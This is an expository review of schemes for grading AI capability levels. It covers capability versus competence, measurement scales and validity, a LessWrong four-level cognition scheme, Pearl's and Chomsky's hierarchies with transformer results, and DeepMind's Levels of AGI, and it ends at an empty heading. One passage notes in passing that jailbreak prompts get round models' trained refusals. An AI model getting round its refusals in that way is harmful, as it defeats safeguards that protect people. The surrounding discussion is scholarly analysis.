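# Capability levels for AI: whether they can be measured, and how capability relates to competence

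## What a capability level is and what measuring one requires

A capability level is one grade in an ordered scheme for classifying artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers and AI companies have proposed many such schemes. Some grade systems by how they work inside, for instance from those that give stored responses to those that learn. Others grade them by comparison with people, by how demanding a task they can manage, or by their effects on the world. The motives are mostly practical. A buyer wants to know whether a system can do a job, and a regulator may want a threshold at which stricter rules begin. A scheme can serve those purposes only if someone can measure its levels, which depends first on what property the levels describe.

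### Performance, capability and competence

Suppose a program that finds routes through mazes can solve every maze up to 20 squares on a side and none that is larger. It scores 80% on a test with 80 small mazes and 20 large ones, but 30% on a test with 30 small mazes and 70 large ones. These scores are its performance, which is how a system scored on a given set of tasks under given conditions. The program's ability to solve mazes up to 20 squares on a side is a capability, and it stayed the same across the tests because the program did not change.

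Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, also uses mazes to separate performance-oriented from capability-oriented evaluation. In Burden's notation, a system π gives a response R(π, μ) to a maze μ, and its performance on that maze is the expected value ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)], for example the share of repeated attempts that reach the exit. A test score averages ψ over the mazes in the test, so it changes with the mix. The largest maze size the system reliably solves is a capability, and it should not depend on which mazes were chosen. The drawback is that the tester has to know what makes a maze hard and infer the capability from a pattern of results, because a single result can mislead. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model may fail an item because the wording was ambiguous or the scoring software misread the answer.

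If the same program controls a delivery robot in an office, the robot's camera may miss a glass partition. The program then plans a route through the partition, and the robot hits the glass. The program's capability is intact, because it would have found a way round given a correct map, but the robot has not delivered anything. Competence is success at reaching goals in actual environments, with the body, tools and time the system has there. Much of it depends on the interface, which is everything the system uses to sense and act: its body, sensors, tools and the software around a model (called the harness).

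*A Case for Competent AI Systems* (Karlapalem, 2023) starts from a 1966 court case about James Liebman, who walked into a closed glass door at a motor inn at night. Liebman was able to avoid obstacles but did not avoid this one. Karlapalem draws the same contrast for AI, between what a system can do and what it does successfully. The paper is a short concept note with no measurements, but the distinction is useful.

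### What it means for a model to "try"

If capability concerns what a system would do, an account of it has to specify the conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. The word "reliably" rules out luck. A program that makes random moves will sometimes get out of a small maze, but we wouldn't say it can solve mazes.

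"Tried" is the harder word, since a route-finder presumably has no intentions, but the account does not require them. A model "tries" to do something, in this thin sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that thing rather than another. Under the behavioural test Harding and Sharadin propose, the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter.

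A program that is solving a maze returns a different route when a new wall blocks its usual one, but the same route when the walls are redrawn in blue. A program that only stores the routes for all 100 test mazes scores 100%, but it returns the old route even when a new wall blocks it. Retrieval therefore explains its output better than solving does, and its perfect score is no evidence that it can solve mazes. Harding and Sharadin cite two similar cases in real models. BERT, an early language model, got its high scores on tests of logical inference largely by using three crude rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs.

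The full definition adds that the conditional must hold under at least one set of background conditions. An evaluator who follows it generates many mazes, picks several sets of conditions (for a language model these include prompts and sampling settings), discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and counts successes among the rest. If few outputs pass that test, the evidence is weak. Reliable success under one set of conditions establishes the capability, but repeated failure may only mean that nobody has yet found the right conditions, so a measured level is better read as a lower bound.

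The conditional helps to distinguish changes in what a chatbot attempts from changes in how likely its attempts are to succeed. Developers often tune chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models far less likely to attempt harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this tuning has little effect on how well a model does when it does attempt them. The success of "jailbreak" prompts, which get round the refusals, fits that view. Prompting a model to reason step by step, by contrast, raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

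Harding and Sharadin acknowledge gaps in their account. A behavioural test cannot separate two abilities that produce identical behaviour under all conditions. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of the test cannot be applied. And if tuning worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt some harmful task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it can no longer do the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest repairing the account by requiring that the model have some action practically available to it, meaning one it is likely enough to produce, that would bring about the result.

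### Two meanings of "competence"

Cognitive scientists use "competence" to mean nearly the opposite of what Karlapalem does. For them, it is underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and behaviour can fall short of it for superficial reasons. The linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance in 1965 to distinguish what speakers know from what they say. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines.

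Firestone uses evidence from psychology to argue that the distinction is useful. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they drop toys because of poor motor control. But removing an obstacle does not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

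Work on language models has kept this usage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer in the required format when asked about someone's false belief, but may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to alternative answers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that performance can overstate or understate competence, as when a student passes a test by cheating or fails it from anxiety despite knowing the material. According to the same paper, researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to discount a success and hardly ever to excuse a failure.

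The program in the office robot is therefore competent in Chomsky's sense, but the robot is not competent in Karlapalem's. From here on, "competence" has only the practical sense, and "underlying ability" means competence in Chomsky's sense. Underlying ability is close to capability, and Harding and Sharadin treat the two as the same. But claims about underlying ability are about what is inside a system, while claims about capability are about what the system would achieve.

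### Types of scale

Whether a system at level 4 is twice as capable as a system at level 2 depends on what kind of scale the levels form. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types. Each type has its own permissible transformations, which are the changes of numbering that leave a measurement equally legitimate. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates these with inches and centimetres. A statement based on a scale is safe only if it stays true under all of that scale's permissible transformations.

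| Scale | Permissible renumbering | Maze example | Statement it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Type of search method | A and B use different methods |
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Place in a contest | A ranks above B |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Ability score with an arbitrary zero | The gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Seconds to reach the exit | A takes twice as long as B |

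Most levels are ordinal at best, so a system at level 4 is not necessarily twice as capable as one at level 2. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists the hardness of minerals as an ordinal scale. On the usual version of it, fluorite is 4 and gypsum is 2, which means only that fluorite scratches gypsum. Relabeling the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 2, 3, 50 would lose no information, but fluorite's number would then be twenty-five times gypsum's instead of twice. Ratios aren't meaningful on an interval scale either, since 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

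*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) places familiar AI numbers on these scales. A leaderboard is ordinal. A capability score from item response theory would be interval. This statistical method estimates ability and question difficulty together from patterns of right and wrong answers. Training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio measurements because each has a true zero, but they measure resources, not capability.

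Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, designed 18 scales of task demand as ratio scales, with zero meaning no demand. They want to be able to claim that an item at level 6 has twice the demand of an item at level 3. By this they mean that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer halves, so that odds of 16 to 1 would fall to 4 to 1. But under their rule of thumb for setting levels, about one person in ten should solve an item at level 2 and about one in a thousand an item at level 4, which makes the second item a hundred times as selective. "Twice the demand" is therefore unclear unless the quantity that doubles is specified. The ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the rubrics show only an ordinal sequence. Zhou and colleagues defend the ratio interpretation partly by noting that researchers commonly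 treat ordinal scales with five or more levels this way, but that custom does not establish that the ratios are real.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) measures the ability of language models against a reference machine, a chosen model that sets the difficulty of each item. If the result is a ratio scale, swapping the reference machine should change only the unit, as in converting kelvin to rankine, without adding an offset, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The paper treats this as a side check, not one of its research questions.

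In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using Stevens's scheme to design statistical software because they think this disregards both the early criticisms of the scheme and several decades of work on data analysis. Their objection doesn't undermine the elementary point about "twice", that a claim isn't about the systems if harmlessly renumbering the levels can make it false.

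### Reliability and construct validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it on something unchanged gives the same result. (In "reliable success", the word describes the system, not the test.) Reliability is hard to check for AI because systems change. Perrier notes that fine-tuning and new data can alter a system in ways that outsiders cannot directly observe, so if two scores differ, the test may be unreliable or the system may have changed.

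A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it claims to measure. A construct is a factor that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe; Burden's examples include gravity and motivation. The program with 100 stored routes scores 100% every time it takes the test, so the test is perfectly reliable but worthless as a measure of maze solving. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler case, a test for stereotyping in language models. Some of its items were facts, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim, and favouring a true sentence doesn't show that a model is stereotyping.

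A test's validity also depends on who or what takes it. Burden imagines giving a human intelligence test to a dog. The dog scores zero, at least partly because it cannot read, so the score is weak evidence of how intelligent dogs are. Similarly, a maze program that accepts only grids of numbers will fail every maze it is given as a photograph.

### Four requirements for a measurable scheme

A scheme of levels can measure capability only if a written test assigns the levels, assessors agree on them, the levels have a real order, and they predict success on new tasks.

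A scheme that sorts maze programs into "beginner", "proficient" and "master", with a one-sentence description of each, lacks a written test that specifies which mazes count, how many a program must solve, and how long it may take. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists details that a capability evaluation should specify, including the system's version, its settings, its tools and how much computation it may use. Without these details, two testers may in effect grade different systems. A published test also needs a definition of the capability it measures. Liu and colleagues examined three well-known language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that poorly defined capabilities were a common problem.

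Assessors disagree when the wording of a level leaves too much to personal judgment. Suppose the top level goes to programs that "understand the maze". One assessor awards it for short routes, and another withholds it because the program found them by trial and error. Careful wording can produce much better agreement, as Zhou and colleagues showed with their demand scales. Five people rated 900 items, with three people rating each item. Before any discussion, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. It was lowest, at 0.70, for knowledge of the social sciences and humanities. GPT-4o's ratings, made with the same rubrics, had an average agreement of 0.86 with the consensus the raters later reached. But all five raters were co-authors, and people who had no part in the project might agree less.

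The third requirement is easy to overlook, because numbering the levels makes them look ordered. Let level 2 be "solves very large mazes" and level 3 "solves mazes whose walls move". A program that copes with moving walls in small mazes but gets lost in large ones has reached level 3 without level 2. Perrier puts the general condition formally: a single scale needs a relation "at least as capable as" that is complete, so that it ranks any two systems, and transitive, so that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. Simple head-to-head comparison can break transitivity. Give three programs marks out of 3 for maze size, moving walls and speed:

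| Program | Size | Moving walls | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on two of three criteria, B beats C on two of three, and C beats A on two of three, so no single ranking can fit all three results.

Finally, a scheme may meet the first three requirements and still be useless if it doesn't help predict performance. Grading maze programs by file size would be easy to specify, give every assessor the same answer and produce an undisputed order, but it wouldn't show which mazes a program will solve. Average benchmark scores have a milder form of this fault. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Zhou and colleagues observe that this average gives no informed estimate of success on a particular problem, even one known to be very easy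 or very hard, and that it is a poor guide to performance on other mathematics tests. Burden regards prediction as a core purpose of evaluation, since calling a system fit for use means predicting how it will do on new tasks. An assessor who knows that the maze program handles mazes 20 squares on a side can make such a prediction about a new maze of 15, but couldn't make it from an 80% score alone.

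## Levels set by how a system turns observations into actions

A maze program that looks up stored routes and one that searches for a way out can get the same score on the same 100 mazes. Some schemes base their levels on such differences in how systems work internally. For example, *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong (an online forum about rationality and AI), describes cognition as a translation from observations to actions and distinguishes four levels of it.

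### The four levels

At level 1, the system works like a lookup table, going from observation to action with no processing in between. The program with stored routes is at this level.

At level 2 an algorithm computes the action from the observation, perhaps with extra data such as memories or current preferences. It uses models, which are internal representations of how things work. The author expects the most useful models to be partial simulations of the environment that the system can combine. A route-finder that searches a map of a maze for a way out is at level 2. If it saves the route and reuses it the next time it sees the same maze, it has created a level 1 response.

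At level 3, an algorithm changes the models to improve them by some measure, mainly by reducing their prediction errors. Suppose the office robot hits the glass partition and then changes how it interprets camera images so that faint reflections count as walls. It can then avoid other glass it has never encountered. If such a change happens after training has ended, it is learning in use, which means that a system changes its own models or skills from experience.

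At level 4, a system changes how its level 3 learning works. A robot at this level might notice that it learns more from collisions than from near misses, and start giving collisions more weight. The author says little about level 4, reasoning that spreading the details could be dangerous.

The post makes two claims about how the levels relate to competence. The first is that, with a given interface, competence depends mostly on level 2. In a familiar environment, it depends on how good the system's current models are, regardless of how the system acquired them. A robot whose map and motor control already suit the office will deliver every parcel whether or not it can learn. The claim assumes a given interface because a good enough interface could make cognition almost irrelevant. The author imagines an agent that can directly set every part of its environment to the state it wants, without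 looking first.

The other claim is that level 3 shows only in new situations. Two robots may behave identically for months, but when a camera fails on each, the one that can learn adjusts while the other keeps bumping into things. The author adds that most current AI systems have only levels 1 and 2 once they are in use, because their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. The author attributes this to the risk that a poor learning process can damage good models.

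### Fruit in a thorny tree

Even if level 3 is visible only in novel circumstances, a system that solves a novel problem doesn't necessarily use level 3. An example from the comments on the post shows why.

A commenter described a hunter-gatherer who wants fruit high in a tree. The usual method is to climb up and shake the branches, but this tree has thorns, so the hunter-gatherer knocks the fruit down with a long branch taken from another tree. The commenter offered this as an example of level 3, since people often call such problem-solving intelligent. The author replied that level 2 could be enough.

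A hunter-gatherer with only level 1 sees high fruit and climbs, because that is the stored response. The climb fails because of the thorns, and if no other stored response fits the situation, the hunter-gatherer goes hungry.

At level 2, the hunter-gatherer already knows that a long stick extends one's reach, that a knock dislodges things that hang loosely, and that branches break off trees. By combining these facts, the hunter-gatherer can predict that hitting the fruit with a broken-off branch will make it fall. This is compositional reasoning, which means solving a new problem by combining known parts or rules, without learning new ones. The plan is new, but the models it draws on have not changed. A pocket calculator does something similar when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and it learns nothing from doing so. This kind of reasoning works only if the hunter-gatherer's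 idea of knocking things down is general enough to apply outside the situations where it was first learned.

Level 3 applies if the fruit does not fall. Suppose the stalks are tougher than expected, and after several failures the hunter-gatherer finds that hooking a stalk and twisting it works. The hunter-gatherer then revises the model of how this fruit hangs and makes better predictions about the next tree of the same kind.

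An observer who only sees the fruit come down cannot tell which of these happened. The observer would also need to know what the hunter-gatherer knew beforehand and whether the episode changed how they would handle other trees. Even a change in later behaviour is ambiguous, because the hunter-gatherer may just have stored the successful plan as a level 1 response.

### Where levels 2 and 3 run together

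The author concedes that level 3 is usually a special case of level 2, because an algorithm that revises models also takes in observations and computes an action. That action changes the system's own cognition instead of the outside world. The author therefore calls the boundary somewhat ambiguous, and adds that an agent could improve itself without level 3 if its existing models already lead to the right behaviour. For example, a robot gets better at its job by following a fixed rule to download the latest floor plan every morning.

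The author also concedes that a language model with frozen weights can act to a limited extent as if it learns, because the text it writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. If it writes "the fruit on this tree twists off", its later answers can use that even though no weight has changed, much as a person can use what they wrote in a notebook. The author reasons that changing one's environment can have the same effect as changing one's models.

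A system's level therefore depends on what an assessor counts as part of the system. The weights alone are at level 2, but the same weights may count as level 3 inside a harness that saves notes and feeds them back.

### The scheme against the four requirements

The post doesn't specify test tasks or how well a system must do on them. An evaluator could build a test from the post's ideas by giving a system a problem that no combination of its present models can solve, letting it practise, and then testing it on a new problem of the same kind. But the evaluator would need to know which models the system already has, and nobody has a full list of these for a large language model.

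It is also doubtful that assessors would agree on a system's level. The commenter and the author placed the same fruit-picker at different levels. The author was also unsure whether a game-playing system that works out which parts of its play are most worth improving belongs at level 3 or level 4. This is partly because the definitions overlap. Level 3 covers changes to level 2 "or level 3", but changing level 3 is supposed to belong to level 4. Memory is also hard to classify. If the robot marks the glass partition on its map, one assessor could call that a stored memory, which is an input at level 2, and another could call it a revised model of the office. A rubric as detailed as the ones Zhou and colleagues wrote for task demands might settle such cases, but nobody seems to have written one.

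The levels are ordered by dependence, since a system cannot revise models unless it has some, and cannot improve its way of learning unless it learns. But a system at a higher level isn't necessarily more capable. A chess program with excellent fixed models beats a beginner who is learning quickly. The order of dependence also has exceptions. Some simple learning programs keep a table of situations and responses and alter the entries that turn out badly, so they learn without having anything at level 2.

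If the author is right, a system's level should also be a poor guide to its success in a familiar environment, where the quality of its level 2 models matters most. The level should help predict which of two equally successful systems will recover better after something changes. An experiment could test the second prediction, but the post reports none. For now, the four levels are most useful as a nominal scale, which names different mechanisms.

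### Pearl's ladder of causation

Some of these troubles come from loose definitions, but two older ladders are defined exactly. The first, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, concerns cause and effect. The hunter-gatherer's plan depended on a causal question, which was what would happen to the fruit if a branch hit it. Pearl sorts questions into three rungs. Association questions ask what we can infer from one observation about another, intervention questions ask what would result from an action, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if things had gone differently. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl states that answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one.

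*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the rungs with an invented disease. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to it. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people develop.

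| Rung | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of treated patients survive? | 74% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone took the drug? | 25% |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would have lived with the drug? | 2% |

Survival would be 25% if every patient got the drug and 40% if none did. The hospital records alone make the drug look excellent because only 32% of untreated patients survive, but the treated patients do well because 74% of them are resistant. In Pearl's notation, the first row of the table is P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and the second is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where X is treatment, Y is survival, and "do" marks an action that overrides the doctors' usual choice.

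Bareinboim and colleagues prove that lower-rung data almost never settle all higher-rung questions. They represent the world by a structural causal model: a set of background variables with given probabilities, and a function for every other variable that computes it from its causes. For a particular model, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches that model on all lower-rung facts also matches it on all higher-rung facts. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them.

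In one of the chapter's examples, a randomised trial finds that half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. In one world that fits this result, survival is a matter of chance and the treatment does nothing. In another, half the population survives only with the treatment and the other half only without it. A patient who had the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first world, but would have lived without it in the second. Both worlds would produce the same trial results, so a larger trial could not show which one is real.

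The theorem does not rule out using causal knowledge from other sources. Someone who fully knows the mechanisms can calculate every answer. Partial knowledge, such as a diagram of which variables influence which, sometimes lets a researcher work out the effect of an action from observations, without an experiment. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information is missing without such knowledge. Even in simple models with n yes-or-no variables, the extra bits needed to specify a higher-rung answer, given the lower-rung one, can grow as n², so doubling the number of variables can roughly quadruple the missing information.

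The order of the rungs on Pearl's ladder rests on proof. Bareinboim and colleagues define each rung by the symbols a question on it may contain, so assessors have little to disagree about when they place a question. Sorting is less mechanical in the language of potential outcomes, another common way to write about causes. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) proposes a way to sort causal quantities in that language. Earlier discussions usually had no explicit rule for doing so.

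But the rungs of Pearl's ladder classify questions and information, not AI systems. A lookup table can hold the right answer to a counterfactual question if someone who knew the answer put it there. A language model trained on reports of drug trials can repeat the result of an intervention that it could not have worked out. To grade systems by the ladder, an evaluator would still need tests that rule out retrieval, which the theorem does not provide.

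### The Chomsky hierarchy

Chomsky's 1956 hierarchy comes closer to sorting systems into levels, because each of its levels corresponds to a type of machine. It ranks formal languages (sets of strings that follow an exact rule) by the memory a machine needs to recognise their members. Each level includes all the languages in the levels below it.

| Rung | Memory needed | Example of a language |
|---|---|---|
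| Regular | A fixed number of internal states | Some 0s followed by some 1s |
| Context-free | Also a stack, with only the top item accessible | Palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | A tape of limited length, accessible anywhere | Any word written twice |
| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape (a Turing machine) | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually stop |

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tried to place neural networks on this ladder by experiment. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from the first three rungs. Some were recurrent networks (RNNs), which read one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size internal state. Others were LSTMs, a type of RNN that can learn to count, or RNNs with an added stack or tape. The rest were transformers, which process all the symbols at once and underlie today's language models.

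Every network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and then faced strings of 41 to 500. The longer strings help to separate level 1 from level 2 in the LessWrong scheme, since a network that has only memorised short strings has nothing stored for long ones. Delétang and colleagues scored the share of output symbols that were correct, kept the best of ten training runs, and counted 90% or more as success. These are five of the tasks, with scores in per cent:

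| Task and rung | RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity check (regular) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary multiplication (context-sensitive) | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
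| Bucket sort (context-sensitive) | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first four tasks and 20% on bucket sort, which puts symbols from a small alphabet in order. The first three columns fit the hierarchy fairly well. The plain RNN solved regular tasks, the RNN with a stack also solved most of the context-free ones, and the RNN with a tape also solved several context-sensitive ones. Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some networks and found what the theory predicts. To reverse a string, the network with a stack pushed each symbol onto the stack until the input ended, then removed them in reverse order.

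The transformer doesn't fit this ordering, because it could sort symbols, a third-level task, but could not reliably tell whether a count was odd or even, a first-level task. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the labels that mark each symbol's position, which take on unfamiliar values in longer strings. They also note that a network may have failed because training did not find the right weights, even though such weights exist.

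### Later work on transformers

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) objected that the Chomsky hierarchy is about recognisers, machines that accept or reject a string, while Delétang and colleagues had trained networks to turn one string into another. Delétang's team had done so because it is hard to generate good examples of strings outside a language. Butoi's team made half of their candidates for such strings by applying a few random edits to valid ones. They retested RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on 18 languages. None of the three got beyond regular languages, except on the context-free language Majority (strings with more of one symbol than of the other), and the transformer mastered fewer languages than the other two.

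The mismatch between transformers and the Chomsky hierarchy persisted under the better design. According to *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), every level of the hierarchy contains languages that a transformer cannot recognise. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) describe two regular languages, one with strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and the other with strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols did far better on longer strings in one language than in the other, though both languages are at the lowest level of the hierarchy.

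C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, separates such cases. Transformers tend to handle inputs longer than those seen in training on tasks that a C-RASP program can express, and to fail on other tasks. C-RASP can express majority but not parity, so the tasks it covers don't line up with the levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. Yang and colleagues found a procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express any given regular language. Across a broad set of regular languages, its results matched the behaviour of transformers better than existing classifications did.

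Even this theory has limits as a basis for tests. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that the theory gives no bound on how long the training strings must be or how many the transformer needs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no such bound on length is computable in general. A transformer that succeeds on every string of up to 500 symbols may therefore fail at 5,000.

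### Written steps and the place of a network

In the main experiments of Delétang and colleagues, the networks had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. Language models now routinely write out their reasoning, which changes their place on the ladder. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps in TC⁰, a fairly weak class of problems. With unlimited written steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, which puts them on the top rung. In the proofs, the written text records the machine's state and the contents of its tape. This is another example of the LessWrong author's second concession, since a network with frozen weights gains power by writing its own context.

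Between those extremes the number of steps matters. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), showed that if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, transformers can recognise all regular languages but nothing beyond context-sensitive ones. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved a finer result. Let CoT(r(n)) be the class of problems that transformers can decide with on the order of r(n) written steps, where n is the length of the input. For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

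CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

The symbol in the middle means that the second class contains everything in the first and more. With n^1.01 steps, for example, transformers can solve problems that no transformer can solve with a number of steps proportional to n. There are therefore infinitely many levels, and a transformer's level depends partly on how many steps it is allowed, which a developer or user can change without changing the weights.

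In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models from 2024 and 2025 on 115 tasks from all four levels of the hierarchy. One task gives the rules of a machine that checks for palindromes. The model has to report how many steps the machine takes on the string "abba", the state it ends in, and how many marks of each kind it leaves. An answer counts as accurate only if every part is right.

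The figures from Dong and colleagues only loosely fit their report that accuracy falls steadily at higher levels of the hierarchy. Averaged over the 12 models, accuracy was 22% on regular tasks, 13% and 16% on two kinds of context-free task, 10% on context-sensitive tasks and 11% at the highest level. GPT-5 scored 7% on the first kind of context-free task and 22% at the highest level. When DeepSeek V3.1 had 32 attempts at each task, it got at least one right for 65% of the second kind of context-free task but only 14% of the regular tasks. Newer models would presumably score higher.

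### What exact definitions gain and leave out

Chomsky's levels have exact definitions, so there is no dispute about whether palindromes are a regular language. The definitions also let researchers learn from an error by Delétang and colleagues. The hierarchy implied that a network that can handle a third-level task should also handle parity, but the transformer did not. Other researchers then found a classification that predicts its behaviour better. The LessWrong scheme is too loosely defined for its predictions to be disproved as clearly.

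The drawback is that the levels describe idealised machines. Every physical computer has finite memory and so, strictly speaking, belongs at the lowest level. The hierarchy also concerns strings of unlimited length, and any finite set of strings is a regular language. Following a Turing machine for 20 steps takes little memory, which may partly explain why the top-level tasks of Dong and colleagues were not the hardest.

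The rungs also rank only the kind of memory a task needs, which is one source of difficulty among several. Duplicating a string and multiplying two binary numbers are both context-sensitive tasks, but the network with a tape scored 100% on the first and 58.5% on the second. Neither ladder accounts for goals, bodies or surroundings, so a system can rank low on either and still be highly competent. For example, a simple lift controller needs only a fixed number of internal states to take people to the right floor.

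## Levels set by comparison with people

Pearl's ladder ranks questions and Chomsky's hierarchy ranks idealised machines, both without reference to people. A more popular approach is to grade a system by comparing its results with people's, regardless of how it works.

### The case for people as the yardstick

Test scores from different fields have no common unit. If one program solves 80% of its mazes and another has a chess rating of 2,400, those numbers don't show which is better at its task. But if the maze program beats half of the people who regularly solve mazes, and the chess program beats 99% of club players, the chess program is clearly further along.

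The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body known for comparing countries' school systems, adds two reasons for comparing AI with people in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025). First, benchmark scores on their own mean little to non-experts, and even AI researchers are unsure what they imply about real-world tasks. Second, human abilities are fairly fixed, so a scale tied to them stays informative as new models surpass one benchmark after another. Much of what buyers and governments want to know, such as which jobs AI could do, already involves comparing AI with people.

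### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from the AI company Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) propose levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They released the scheme in 2023 and revised it in 2025. By then, they had renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". The examples in the table date from 2023.

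| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4 Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
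| 5 Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

Percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing should compare a system with people who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent" is only the name of a level here and does not mean that a system succeeds in real environments.

The last two columns show a separate axis, generality, which is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. A general system has to cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its level is the one it reaches on most of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged chatbots such as ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics, so they classed them as Emerging AGI overall.

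Morris and colleagues do not write their rule in symbols, but it amounts to this. Let F(t) be the share of skilled adults whom a system equals or beats at task t. A general system reaches level N if

F(t) ≥ p(N) for at least a share q of the tasks in a set T,

where p(N) is 0.5 at level 2, 0.9 at level 3 and 0.99 at level 4. The scheme gives the values of p but not of q or T.

Levels of AGI grades systems by their results, regardless of mechanism. It gives a program with stored routes the same grade as one that searches for a way out if their results are equally good, whereas the LessWrong scheme puts the first program lower. Morris and colleagues argue that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so a definition that required it would be impractical. The success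 of transformers, which do not learn as people do, also suggests that AGI need not resemble a brain. Morris and colleagues accept that research into the inner workings of models may one day make measures of process useful.

The levels also reflect a system's potential rather than its deployment, so a system qualifies once it has shown it can do the tasks, even if legal or ethical reasons prevent its use. In this report's terms, the levels describe capability rather than competence.

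Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark for the scheme because developing one is so complex and needs contributions from many organisations and disciplines. They wanted a "living" benchmark that testers keep adding tasks to.

### Placing systems by expert judgement

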